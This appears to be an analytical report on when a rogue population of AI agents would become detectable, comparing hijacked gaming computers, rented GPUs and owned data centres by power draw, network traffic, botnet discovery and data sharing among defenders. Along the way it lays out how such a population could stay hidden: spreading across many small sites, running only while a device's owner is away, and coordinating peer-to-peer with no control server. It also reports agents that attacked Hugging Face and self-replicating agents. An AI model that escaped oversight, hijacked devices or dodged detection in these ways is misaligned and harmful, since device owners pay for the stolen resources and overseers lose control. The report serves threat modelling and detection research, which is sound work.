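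Petals handles failures by keeping a copy of everything the user's machine has sent to each part of the chain. If a server disappears, another server with the same layers uses the copy to rebuild the cache. Borzunov and colleagues tested this with a small model on four GPUs, simulating a 1% chance of failure each time one part passed its results to the next. The failures slowed Petals from 10.7 to 2.17 tokens a second when it was writing 1,024 tokens. A system that started over after each failure didn't finish within an hour.

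That failure rate is harsh, but the volunteers' devices were otherwise much better than hijacked ones would be. Volunteers want the system to work, so they leave their computers on and fix them when they break. The owner of a hijacked gaming computer might start a game that needs the whole graphics card, or close the lid. If each of 20 devices stayed available for four hours at a time on average, one would drop out about every 12 minutes. The speeds achieved with volunteers' devices are therefore closer to an upper limit for hijacked devices than to their typical speed.

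### What scattered devices could do well

Scattered devices are best suited to running many independent agents, each using a small model. These agents could search for information, write messages or try simple attacks, and most of this work can wait a few hours. When a device switches off, only the one or few agents running on it stop. Twenty 16 GB cards running separate copies at 20 tokens a second each would produce 400 tokens a second in total, compared with the 150 or so that a single model split across devices could produce over a slow upload connection.

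The best argument against this arrangement is that many weak agents may not be able to do what one strong agent can. If a small model can't find a way into a well-defended server, a thousand copies may fail in much the same way. Sharing what they learn as text would help and takes little bandwidth, but hard problems often require one agent to follow a long chain of reasoning without losing track.

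A large split model would be better at such problems, but slow. Software can't remove the delay caused by distance, because a signal takes about 25 milliseconds to travel 5,000 kilometres through optical fibre. An agent could avoid much of this delay by using devices that are close together. With 5 milliseconds between neighbours, 20 devices could write about ten tokens a second, and guessing upcoming tokens correctly could raise that further. This is the strongest case for a split model, and it is fast enough for useful work. But it needs 20 suitable computers in one area, all on at once, plus spares. A single rented server with eight H200s could do the same job for about 11 agents without these problems.

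Splitting may also become less necessary. In AI Engineer's *The Desktop Frontier* (2026), Ahmad Osman predicts that in roughly 18 months, a single 32 GB gaming card will run a model as capable as GLM 5.2, which is large and open-weight. The largest models will probably have improved by then too, so agents on home computers would still be behind them, but they might be able to do work that now needs a whole server.

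Training a large model this way is much less realistic than running one. After each step of ordinary training, the devices must combine their updates, and *Agora* (2026) notes that a standard method moves about twice the size of those updates through each participant's connection. For a 27-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, that is 108 GB, which takes 2.4 hours per step at 100 megabits per second, and a training run has many thousands of steps. Crashes can slow training further. *Go With The Flow* (2025) describes an earlier system in which a failure at the wrong moment doubles the training time.

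Researchers are making progress on both problems. *Agora* describes a system for training over home connections with devices that join and leave. The compression methods that cut communication by a factor of 500 would reduce those 2.4 hours to 17 seconds. But compression doesn't reduce the amount of calculation. One stage of Kimi K2.6's training would take two million hours on an H100. If gaming cards were a quarter as fast and ran for six hours a day, finishing in a month would take about 44,000 of them.

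Adjusting an existing model is far more practical than training one from scratch. Borzunov and colleagues found it easier than generating text on scattered devices, because the model can process a whole training example in one trip across the devices, rather than one per token. Petals leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones on the user's machine. A rogue population could use a system like this to specialise a large model for a particular job, even if its devices were far too slow to train one.

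## What traces would AI running on hijacked devices leave?

A rogue AI population on a million hijacked home computers could draw as much power as a very large data centre without showing up in utilities' or internet providers' totals. Each computer would still leave traces that its owner or security software could find, and software captured from one computer could lead investigators to many others.

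### Noise, heat and missing memory

A gaming computer that runs a model all day might draw an extra 200 watts. Nearly all of that becomes heat, about as much as two seated people give off. The fans speed up to remove it, and the owner might hear them at night or find the computer warm in the morning.

Games might also start to stutter. The heavily compressed version of Qwen3.8-27B uses about 12 GB of graphics memory while handling one long conversation. That leaves about 4 GB on a 16 GB card, and many recent games need more.

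Criminals who mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers also risk being noticed, because mining slows the computer down (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2019, *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*). Some mining programs therefore run only while the computer is idle. AI agents that did the same would disturb the owner less, but they would have to stop working whenever the owner used the computer.

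An owner who notices the effects of the computing will probably blame dust, an ageing graphics card or a bad update, and few would suspect a language model.

The weights are easier to recognise. The owner is unlikely to miss the 10 to 19 GB they take up on the disk, which is less than many games, but a scanner could identify an unmodified copy of a published model within seconds by comparing it with the original. Plenty of people run such models at home for fun, so a match alone wouldn't show that the device was hijacked. A security program could ask the owner whether they installed the model, and a "no" would be strong evidence of a break-in.

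From outside, an agent on a home computer looks much like a person using it, and one person interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues thought trying to tell them apart was futile. Software on the computer itself can detect more, such as a program that holds 12 GB of graphics memory and keeps running overnight.

However, security software only helps if it is installed and can recognise the malware. In December 2025, researchers at XLab, part of the Chinese security company Qianxin, described a huge new botnet. VirusTotal checks files with many antivirus programs at once, and very few of them recognised the botnet's files at the time.

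### An extra 4.8 kilowatt-hours a day

Running at 200 watts for 24 hours uses 4.8 kilowatt-hours (kWh). This stands out more in places where households use less electricity. The average American household used 865 kWh a month in 2024, or about 28 kWh a day, according to EIA's *Residential electric bills in Hawaii and Connecticut are twice those* (2025). A typical British household uses 2,500 kWh a year, or about 7 kWh a day, according to *Review of typical domestic consumption values* (2026), a decision by Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem. The table adds figures for two states from EIA's *2024 Average Monthly Bill*.

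| Household | Usual use per day | Increase from one hijacked computer |
|---|---|---|
| Average in Louisiana | 39.5 kWh | 12% |
| Average in the United States | 28.4 kWh | 17% |
| Average in California | 16.5 kWh | 29% |
| British, high use | 10.4 kWh | 46% |
| British, typical use | 6.8 kWh | 70% |
| British, low use | 4.4 kWh | 110% |

At the average American price of 16.5 cents per kWh, the computer would add about $24 to a monthly bill of $144. Air conditioning can easily add more than that in a hot month. In Britain, someone living alone in a small flat could see their electricity use double, and would have good reason to look for the cause.

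These figures assume that the computer runs all day. If it runs for six hours a day, the extra electricity falls to 1.2 kWh, which is 18% of the typical British figure and 4% of the American average, an increase few Americans would notice.

A million hijacked computers drawing an extra 200 watts each would use an extra 200 megawatts in total. Google's data centre in Omaha uses about 237 megawatts to run its computers, which analysts can estimate from the fans on its cooling towers. The hijacked computers would have no cooling towers, and their load would be spread over a million electricity meters.

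The hijacked devices would not stand out even in national electricity totals. If all one million devices were in the United States and ran all year, they would use about 1.75 terawatt-hours. That would add 0.12% to the roughly 1,480 terawatt-hours American homes use each year, based on EIA's figure of 143 million residential customers. By comparison, the average household's use rose by 2% between 2023 and 2024.

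A utility could see the extra load in one home's half-hourly readings. A typical British household draws 285 watts on average, so a steady extra 200 watts through the night would be obvious to anyone who looked. But a new freezer or dehumidifier could add a similar load, so contacting every customer whose usage rose this way would produce too many false alarms to be practical.

### What crosses the home connection

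An independent agent's largest transfer comes at the start, when the computer receives the model's weights. These are 10 to 19 GB, which would take about 15 to 25 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second and look something like a game download to an internet provider.

Sending even the smaller version to a million computers would mean transferring 10 petabytes (10 million GB). One server sending data at 10 gigabits per second would need about three months, so the files would probably have to come from a large public host or from the hijacked computers themselves. A public host might notice a million extra downloads of an obscure model, since the 8,608 collections of modified models that Bollinger and colleagues mention averaged about 5,000 downloads each (43.1 million in total). It might miss them if the model were a popular official release. If the computers passed the files to one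 another, each home that sent a copy would upload at least 10 GB, which is unusual for a household that mostly streams films.

After that, the traffic depends on how the agents use the computers. An agent running a whole model on its own device needs to send very little. Even if it shared every word it wrote, it would upload only about 10 megabytes a day, the size of a few photographs.

Splitting a model across many devices would make it slower and much more conspicuous. Each device has to send about 16 KB to the next one for every token, or 1.4 GB a day for a single agent writing one token a second. With a hundred agents sharing the chain, each device would upload about 140 GB a day. An internet provider could easily pick out a home that did this, and the owner's video calls would suffer if the connection was slow.

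Searching for new devices also produces network traffic. According to Bollinger and colleagues, an agent that spread between machines would look like a swarm of bots. Internet providers and security companies have looked for such swarms for years, though they would have no particular reason to connect this one with AI.

### Can anyone recognise a language model in encrypted traffic?

Encryption hides the content of a message but usually not its length. Chatbots normally send their replies in small pieces as they write them, so the sizes of the encrypted packets reflect the lengths of the words. The time between packets also depends on how fast the model generates text.

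In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used the size and timing of encrypted replies to identify the topic of a conversation. They asked 28 commercial models questions about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained software to pick out the money-laundering questions from those two measurements alone. For 17 of the models, they project that the software could find 5 to 20% of these conversations with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic.

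The projection is less certain than it sounds, because software that wrongly flagged one in 4,000 ordinary conversations would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 11,716 of them. At that rate, it would raise two or three false alarms in 10,000 ordinary conversations and have at most a 20% chance of finding the one conversation it was looking for among them, so most alerts would be wrong.

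A second study comes closer to the case of a hijacked computer, because the researchers ran fairly small open-weight models on their own server. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models of about 3 to 15 billion parameters. Their software identified the model behind an exchange with 97.7% accuracy. The most useful clue was the pattern of bursts, or runs of packets sent in the same direction. With 20 models to choose from, accuracy was 92%. In a separate test, rewording the prompts cut accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%.

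In these tests the software always had to choose from a list of known models, and the researchers had already separated each exchange from all other traffic. Someone watching a home connection would first have to find the language-model traffic among the films, games and software updates, then distinguish the rogue AI's traffic from the family's ordinary use of chatbots, which neither study attempted.

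Whether these methods would work on traffic between hijacked devices depends on what the devices send:

- If each agent has a whole model on its own device, the model's words never cross the network one at a time, so there is no stream to recognise. An observer would see only the web pages the agent visits and the messages it sends.
- If one device runs a model and streams the replies to others, the traffic would closely resemble what Pouryousef and colleagues recorded. Their method might well work, although they didn't test it between homes.
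- If the devices share a split model, each token produces a block of data of the same size, however long the word is. The method in *Whisper Leak* would lose its main clue. But a steady beat of identical blocks between two homes would be a strange pattern in itself, and someone could probably write a rule to find it.

Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded teams of two to five agents. From the traffic between the agents and their model, the software identified which of ten kinds of task a team was doing with up to 90.7% accuracy, without access to what the agents sent one another. When the researchers trained it on teams organised in one way and tested it on teams organised in another, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. Nobody has recordings of a rogue population to train on, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

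*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) notes that major AI providers now group several tokens together and pad their messages, which makes packet sizes less informative.

### How researchers found Kimwolf

Most botnets need a way to receive orders. The malware on each device usually contains the name of a control server, such as a web domain, which the device looks up to find the server's current address. The company or organisation that answers these lookups can count them.

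These lookups helped expose Kimwolf, the botnet that XLab described in 2025. On 24 October, a partner in the security industry gave XLab a copy of unfamiliar malware. The malware's control domain was already second in a popularity ranking published by Cloudflare, an internet company that answers domain lookups for many users. A week later it was first, ahead of Google. CyberScoop reports that the botnet then gained widespread attention from researchers.

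Kimwolf encrypted its domain lookups, which would have hidden them from the home's internet provider. The lookups still had to go to a company that could answer them, and so many devices looked up the same obscure domain name that it rose to the top of a public list.

The ranking showed that something big was happening, but researchers needed the malware to find out what. According to XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed*, its analysts took the first copy apart and used what they learned to search for others. Their systems captured eight more in November. A further copy, captured on 30 November, contained a control domain that XLab took over. Infected devices then began contacting XLab's server instead of the criminals', which let XLab count them.

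On 4 December, about 1.83 million internet addresses connected to control servers that XLab had taken over. That figure could overstate the number of devices, because home addresses change and one device can appear under several of them. It could also be too low, because many devices were switched off at any given time and others were using control servers that XLab hadn't taken over. XLab concluded that the botnet had more than 1.8 million devices, mostly Android television boxes that couldn't run a capable language model.

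XLab also concluded with high confidence that the same group was behind Kimwolf and Aisuru, an older botnet. Two apps uploaded to VirusTotal, one containing Kimwolf and the other Aisuru, carried the same digital signature, made out to an invented name that appeared nowhere else on the internet. On 8 December, XLab found a server with a script that installed both.

Others knew about Kimwolf before XLab did. Unknown parties took down its control domains at least three times, and XLab says it published its analysis partly to end the silence about it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a newer version on 3 February 2026 while following up these disclosures. Kimwolf had survived the takedowns in December, and its operators had since moved to a system for finding control servers that was harder to shut down.

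### Networks without a central server

A network of 10,000 devices would never reach the top of Cloudflare's ranking, and some botnets don't store a control server's address in their malware. In KadNap, which mainly infects Asus routers, each device queries others over a peer-to-peer system until one supplies the current address. KadNap has just over 14,000 devices, less than a hundredth of Kimwolf's total, but Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the network company Lumen, still found it and has monitored it since August 2025.

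KadNap's peer-to-peer design made the botnet harder to map but did not make it invisible. The last device in the chain of queries should change over time, but *DHTs, Botnets, and KadNap* reports a flaw that kept it the same in all samples going back to August 2025.

Agents might need less coordination than ordinary malware does, because an agent with its own model can decide what to do next instead of waiting for orders as a bot does. In Palisade's experiment, each copy of Qwen broke into the next machine without contacting a central server. If a rogue population worked entirely like this, defenders would have no control domain to take over.

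But agents that never communicate can't divide up a task, and if an owner switches off one agent's computer, the others can't finish its work. To avoid these losses, the agents would need some way to find one another, and defenders could look for it.

Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees also raised the possibility that agents increasingly write their own software for each job, so a description of one might not fit the next. This is a serious problem for defenders, who rely heavily on such descriptions. It would be less of a problem on home computers if the agents all used the same published weights and similar programs to run them, because the 10 GB weights file would stay the same even when the agents wrote new software.

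The other was that a rogue agent would probably repair the weakness it had used to break in, to keep other intruders out. KadNap may be an example of human attackers doing something similar, because it sends each router a file that blocks the port normally used for remote logins, although the paper says this sign has no direct equivalent among human attackers. A router that becomes more secure without explanation is worth investigating, but the intruder could be ordinary malware.

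### The public record that mining left

Criminals who mine cryptocurrency on hijacked devices are about as scattered as rogue agents would be. Researchers have still been able to estimate their total earnings, because the miners have to collect their money.

Each mining program gives its pool the address of the wallet that should receive its share of the earnings. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil collected about 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019 and identified about 1.2 million as mining malware or its supporting programs. They extracted the wallet addresses by examining the files and running them on isolated computers. Then they looked up each wallet at the main pools and added up the payments that several of the pools published.

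Criminals had mined at least 4.37% of all the Monero in circulation, worth roughly $58 million. The mining pools' public statistics revealed this. The currency's own records would not have, because Monero is designed to conceal who pays whom.

The total is a firm minimum because it counts real payments. It is probably too low, since it leaves out malware that nobody captured and pools that didn't publish their payments. The dollar value is even less certain because nobody knows when the criminals sold their coins.

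The researchers also grouped the samples into more than 11,000 campaigns, partly by checking which ones paid into the same wallet. One wallet address could link thousands of infected computers whose owners didn't know each other.

Running an AI model doesn't leave the same traces as mining cryptocurrency. The model's output doesn't have to go to a pool, no one pays for each token, and no public ledger records the work. If the agents earned cryptocurrency, investigators might trace the money, but they would learn only how much the agents had been paid, not how many computers they used.

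Researchers had a similar problem with mining programs that run inside web pages. Without wallet records, they had to estimate how many people visited a page and multiply by the speed of an average computer. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil call this method highly inaccurate and point to the wide variation between studies' results. An estimate of hidden inference based on the number of vulnerable computers and their average speed would have the same weakness.

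### What could take its place?

The best substitute is probably pooled data from security software. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil relied on this kind of sharing for most of their samples, which came from VirusTotal and Palo Alto Networks. For rogue inference, security companies could count computers where an unfamiliar program ran a language model for long periods and the owner denied installing it.

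They wouldn't need to see every computer. Suppose the world has a billion personal computers, a rogue population has hijacked a million of them, and one security company protects 20 million. If its customers are as likely to be affected as anyone else, 20,000 of them will have a hijacked computer. If its software makes them ten times safer, there will still be 2,000, plenty for an estimate of the total. But if the population has hijacked only a thousand computers, the company would expect to find about two affected customers at best. (All of these numbers are invented.)

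Finding the 2,000 would be the hard part. If 1% of the company's customers run language models for their own purposes, 200,000 computers would have similar software and loads. Asking the owners would rule out most of these computers, but some owners wouldn't reply and others would have forgotten what they installed.

Bollinger and colleagues propose a related system, in which developers volunteer security logs from their own computers to a shared database. The logs would record which files each program opened, which other programs it started and whom it contacted. They rate the potential value as high but the practicality as low, because recording any of this requires monitoring software on the computer itself. They also warn that a malicious operator would never contribute. That matters much less for hijacked devices, whose owners are victims and would be glad to learn about the intrusion.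 A bigger problem is that people who volunteer logs are probably harder to hack than everyone else.

Neither system would cover television boxes and home routers, which rarely run security software. Those devices are too weak to run a capable model, which limits the gap, but agents could still use them to relay traffic. Privacy is a more serious obstacle, because a list of every program on a family's computer reveals a lot about them. Companies would therefore have to collect much less than they technically could.

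### One captured copy

A larger network gives defenders more chances to capture a copy of its software. Suppose each hijacked computer has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of being examined by someone who saves the software and recognises it as a rogue AI. The chance of this happening at least once in a year is about 10% with 100 computers, 63% with 1,000 and nearly 100% with 10,000. The true chance for each computer is unknown and could be much lower, but it rises as more people learn what to look for.

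A captured agent could be more informative than ordinary malware. Investigators could run it on an isolated computer, watch what it tried to contact, and read its instructions and any notes it kept about unfinished work. Symantec's decoy exposed one agent's goals and tools using only the text the agent sent to a model.

If the agents cooperate, a captured copy will probably also contain the addresses of some others. In a peer-to-peer network where each device stores the addresses of 20 others, one device leads to 20, those lead to up to 400, and five steps could lead to as many as 3.2 million. Investigators would reach fewer in practice, because many addresses would overlap or be out of date and home routers block most incoming connections. XLab didn't need to trace Kimwolf's devices this way because the devices connected to it themselves.

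If the agents don't communicate at all, finding one copy wouldn't directly reveal any others. Security companies could still use it to write a description of the agent's files and behaviour, and send that to millions of computers overnight. The description might miss copies that had changed too much, but the companies would have their first confirmed example to search for. A network spread too thinly to affect any electricity or traffic statistics could therefore still be discovered because somebody took a noisy computer to a repair shop.

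## At what size would a rogue AI population become visible?

If each eight-GPU server ran 50 busy agents, a rogue AI population on a single site would probably become visible from outside at about 62,500 agents. The same population spread over a hundred sites might never be visible from outside, and only people with access to the accounts, invoices or buildings might notice it. On hijacked home computers, a population could become visible at a few thousand agents, because each computer gives someone another chance to capture the software.

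### From one GPU to 100,000

The table assumes H100s that draw 1 kilowatt each, 50 busy agents for every eight GPUs, and a population that pays its bills. It covers both rented and owned machines.

| H100s | Power | Busy agents | Who would probably notice | Who could recognise rogue AI | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 kW | 6 | Nobody, unless the machine belongs to someone else | Anyone who examined the machine | High that outsiders would miss it |
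| 8 | 8 kW | 50 | A cloud company's fraud team, if the payment or identity looked wrong | The cloud company, after a complaint about an attack | High that outsiders would miss it; low on how often a cloud company would catch it |
| 100 | 100 kW | 625 | A small cloud company, a landlord or a technician | An investigator with access to the servers | Moderate; Malaysia finds mines of this size, but mainly through stolen power |
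| 1,000 | 1 MW | 6,250 | A utility asked for a new connection, a chip supplier | An investigator with access to the servers | Low; hardly any known cases involve paying customers |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 62,500 | Permit offices, suppliers, and satellite analysts looking at the right place | An investigator with access, or staff who wondered who was in charge | Moderate that analysts could identify a data centre; the main test was small |
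| 100,000 | 100 MW | 625,000 | Almost anyone who tracks data centres | An investigator with access, or staff who wondered who was in charge | High that someone would notice; low that they would suspect a rogue AI |

A larger cluster is much easier to notice, but not much easier to recognise as running a rogue AI. Epoch AI can estimate how much power a large site uses without knowing who uses the computers. To recognise a rogue AI, someone has to see inside the machines or read what the agents write, and neither is easier at a larger site.

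A bigger population deals with more people, who may complain. Bollinger and colleagues note that when agents run on their own hardware, reports from people who encounter them may be the only outside record. But no government or company has committed to investigating such reports.

Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 misbehaving agents on OpenAI's message board. This is the largest such group on record, and it would be near the middle of the table. Running them all at once would have taken about 190 GPUs at 50 agents per server, or about 860 at the rate NVIDIA reports for a large model on H200s. Both numbers are far below the 10,000 GPUs at which a site might show up in satellite images.

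### From 100 devices to a million

Hijacked devices need a separate scale because they have different observers. This table assumes that each device is a gaming computer that runs one agent, draws an extra 200 watts and is on for six hours a day, so a quarter of the agents are working at any moment.

| Devices | Extra power if all run at once | Agents working at any moment | Who would probably notice | Who could recognise rogue AI | Confidence |
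|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 kW | 25 | A few owners, who would blame something else | A security researcher who happened to get a copy | High that most such groups would go unrecognised for a while |
| 1,000 | 200 kW | 250 | Some owners and repair shops | A security researcher who got a copy | Low; it depends on how often anyone examines a device |
| 10,000 | 2 MW | 2,500 | Security companies | Security companies, once they had a copy | Moderate; researchers have found a botnet of 14,000 routers |
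| 100,000 | 20 MW | 25,000 | Security companies, perhaps the host of the model files | Security companies, once they had a copy | Fairly high, if the agents share files or contact one another |
| 1,000,000 | 200 MW | 250,000 | Security companies, and internet companies if the devices contact a central server | Security companies, once they had a copy | High that someone would notice; moderate that they would soon recognise AI |

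A population spread across 10,000 hijacked devices would have only about 2,500 agents working at once, but someone could examine any of the 10,000 machines. A single owned site could run 25 times as many agents before satellite analysts could see much. Security companies have decades of practice finding hijacked devices, while utilities and satellites are almost useless for that purpose.

Researchers found the KadNap and Kimwolf botnets, which had 14,000 and 1.8 million devices, but nobody knows how many similar networks they have missed. Both botnets also ran ordinary malware, which researchers already knew how to analyse. An unfamiliar program running a popular language model might confuse them for longer.

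### Where a single site crosses the line

To convert the 10-megawatt line into a number of agents, divide the GPUs at the line by the GPUs in each server, then multiply by the agents each server can run:

10,000 ÷ 8 × 50 = 62,500

| Agents per eight-GPU server | Agents at 10,000 GPUs | Roughly comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12,500 | A large model on H200s |
| 50 | 62,500 | A middle case |
| 200 | 250,000 | A small model on H100s, with fairly short conversations |

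So the model the agents use can change the answer by a factor of 20. The detection threshold is also uncertain. If it is just above 3.2 megawatts, the size of the largest data centre the satellite test missed, the middle case falls to about 20,000 agents and the lowest to about 4,000.

Better chips let more agents run before they become visible, because visibility depends on power and cooling. Ten megawatts could run about 5,000 B300s at 2 kilowatts each. At 160 agents per server, those chips could run 100,000 agents on a large model. With full racks of GB300s, the same power could run closer to 290,000.

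All these figures are for busy agents. If the agents spent nine-tenths of their time waiting for replies, the same site could support up to ten times as many.

### The same agents on a hundred sites

If the 62,500 agents ran on 100 sites, each site would have about 100 GPUs, 625 agents and a load of 100 kilowatts. From outside, each would look like a business with a lot of refrigeration. The world has between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres larger than that, so 100 more would add at most 1%.

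Spreading out has drawbacks, because each site needs its own space, electricity and maintenance. At Epoch AI's price for large data centres, each site would cost about $3.8 million. If each of a hundred sites had one lease, one electricity account and one hardware delivery, together they would produce 300 sets of records. The Malaysian mining operation in Johor allegedly had a manager and two technicians for four premises. At that ratio, a hundred sites would need 75 people, any of whom might reveal the operation.

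If the AIs rented GPUs instead, they would have to get past account managers and fraud checks rather than landlords and technicians. At $3 per GPU-hour, each of a hundred accounts would cost about $2.6 million a year, and the whole population would cost $263 million. Earning or stealing that much money might attract more attention than the computing.

Nobody has measured how likely a site is to be reported. If each of 100 sites had a 1% chance per year, the chance of at least one report in a year would be 63%. At 5% per site, it would be over 99%. A population this spread out would be quite likely to lose a site, but it might lose only 1% of its agents.

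### Does growth force a population into view?

Some people expect growth to expose a rogue population because every added machine means another account, payment or owner whose device has been hijacked. After their interviews, Bollinger and colleagues concluded that finding such traces is considerably harder than theory suggests. In theory, they argue, an escaped agent should be easier to monitor from outside than one misbehaving within an institution, because acquiring resources should leave traces. In the LessWrong discussion *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication*, a participant who worries about self-copying AI still has "no doubt" that human defences would slow it a lot.

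Others, including Palisade Research, think that small units can multiply without any of them becoming conspicuous. Palisade's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that replicating agents would have "no single off switch". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* is similarly pessimistic and mostly offers organisations preventive measures, such as limits on spending and on the number of agents. IAPS's *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* treats a sustained loss of control over rogue deployments as a tail risk, unlikely but very serious.

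Both sides could be right about the same population. Suppose people notice five of the hundred sites in a year. If a different person handles each site and closes the case, the population loses 5% of its machines and can replace them with modest growth. If one person compares the five cases and finds that the same company paid for all the servers, investigators can look for the other 95 sites. The dispute therefore depends mostly on whether observers share what they find.

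The Hugging Face attack shows how much difference this can make. OpenAI reports that on 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of its internal network. Responders traced the scan to a cybersecurity test and found the agents' message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' heavy activity crashed the server that held the board. The crash exposed the agents, but it didn't alert the people leading the response to the earlier finding.

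According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI got in touch when Hugging Face disclosed the attack, but neither company realised that the agents were OpenAI's. Hugging Face had recognised that the attackers were AI agents but couldn't tell whose they were, and OpenAI had the agents' records but didn't know they had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection four days later, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

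A government could have the same problem. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution emerged as a key need because the international response depended on it.

### A model of growth and loss

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, offer a way to make the dispute more precise. They adapt a model from ecology to agents that work together to gain computing and add more agents:

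τ × dN/dt = N × (κ × p(N) − μ)

Here N is the number of agents, τ is the time one attempt takes, and p(N) is the chance that the attempt succeeds. A successful attempt adds κ agents per existing agent. During each attempt, the population loses a share μ of its agents, for instance because someone finds them or their money runs out. The population grows if κ × p(N) is larger than μ.

Cooperation can make the success rate p(N) rise with the number of agents, since a larger group can try more approaches and share what works. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time but would need a 20% success rate to replace its losses. The rate reaches 20% at about 463 agents. Populations smaller than that shrink, and larger ones keep growing. Crawley and Tanaka chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured how success at acquiring computing changes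 with group size.

If a threshold like this exists, a surviving population might never be very small, which is when observers would most like to catch it. It could start with several hundred agents already working together, as the agents at OpenAI did. In this example, it could then grow from 463 agents to 62,500 on one site before satellite analysts had much chance of seeing it.

Crawley and Tanaka assume that μ stays constant as the population grows, but they suggest letting it vary, since larger populations may face more detection. The two sides disagree about a similar question. If observers work separately, finding one agent doesn't endanger the others, so μ stays about the same. If they pool their records, each discovery makes the next one easier, and μ rises with N.

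The share of agents lost might not have to rise much. Suppose each success doubles the population, so κ is 1. With Crawley and Tanaka's example numbers, to stop a population of 1,000 from growing, observers would have to remove 22% of the agents during each attempt. They would have to remove 28% for a population of 10,000 and 34% for 100,000. If pooling raised losses faster than this as the population grew, growth would eventually stop.

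How quickly observers find and remove agents also matters. Palisade's agents took about 45 minutes to make a copy. Suppose observers needed eight weeks on average to find and remove an agent, about the time between the first sighting of the message board at OpenAI and the company's discovery that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The population would lose only about 0.06% of its agents in 45 minutes, so it could grow even if only one in 1,800 copying attempts succeeded. The required success rate would be much higher in practice, because this estimate leaves out the shortage of suitable machines and the alarms that failed attempts would set off. Still, even excellent pooling of information would be of little use if the results took two months to reach anyone.

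Cooperation also exposes the agents, because investigators can follow their communications from one machine to the next. Agents that never communicate avoid this risk, but in the model they can grow only if each is capable enough on its own.

### What would observers have to share?

Bollinger and colleagues found that no institution combines network, financial and public records to look for AI outside human control. One of their interviewees called voluntary data-sharing "deeply unlikely" because of mistrust and poor incentives, and thought only regulation would change this. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) points out that when agents move between short-lived machines, any one host may show only part of a campaign. It adds that nobody has established which kind of detection system would catch most such agents, or how many false alarms it would raise.

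Pooling information has worked for a related problem. Bollinger and colleagues describe an observatory run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which examined more than 183,000 AI transcripts that users had shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026. It identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming, in which an AI pursues hidden goals while avoiding oversight. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, an increase no individual user could have seen. But those users had noticed something odd and posted it, whereas a utility or cloud company would have nothing to report about a customer that looked ordinary.

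Combined records need something in common that innocent customers don't share, such as a payment account linked to several false identities or an internet address found on a captured device. Otherwise, adding more records could just produce a longer list of innocent customers. Suppose ten cloud companies each had one customer with a slightly strange registration, and all ten customers signed up from the same device. The companies would have good reason to investigate, but only if they could compare device identifiers.

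Tracking chips from the factory would be another way to pool information. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an international AI agreement into controlling known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect only the search for hidden chips to become unmanageable as clusters shrink. New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and one firm, ASML, makes all the machines for printing the most advanced circuits. A registry of who owned each chip, kept from the factory onward, would work much the same whether the chips were at one site or a hundred.

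One of the agreements they review would require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100s. That is two servers, enough for 100 agents at 50 per server, compared with 62,500 agents at the 10-megawatt line. So a registry could, in principle, make far smaller populations visible. But it wouldn't reveal what the chips were doing, and inspectors would still have to find the millions of chips already sold. A registry limited to AI chips would also miss the graphics cards in home computers.

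### When a population changes machines

A rogue AI population might use several kinds of computing at once or move from one to another. Each change exposes it to new observers, and the earlier ones may still have records of its activity.

| Change | Who gains a view | What they could connect |
|---|---|---|
| From hijacked devices to rented GPUs | Cloud companies, payment firms | A new account with money or addresses found on a captured device |
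| From rented GPUs to owned servers | Suppliers, landlords, utilities | A hardware buyer with a former cloud customer |
| From a company's AI service to open weights | Whoever provides the new machines | The end of one account's requests with the start of another's load |
| From rented GPUs to hijacked devices | Device owners, security companies | Software on home computers with files left on a rented server |

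Rogue agents could be especially exposed when they move from hijacked devices to rented GPUs, because a cloud account, unlike a hijacked computer, needs an identity and a source of money. If a security company had already captured a copy of one of the agents, it might find details that the cloud company could match to a customer, but the two companies would have to share information.

A rogue AI that combined several kinds of computing would have a wide range of possible witnesses. The agent that Symantec's decoy captured did, although people had set it up. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes it as recruiting other AI agents for a cryptomining operation. The owners of the exposed models could have read its plans, the owners of infected machines could have found the miner, and a mining pool could have seen where the earnings went.

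### How the lines move

More efficient models let a population grow without more hardware. If the computing each agent needed halved every year, which is an assumed rate, a 10-megawatt site that supports 62,500 agents today would support 250,000 in two years and look the same from outside. More efficient chips would also increase the computing available from the same power. At the rates Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site, 10 megawatts would provide nearly three times as much computing in late 2028 as it does now.

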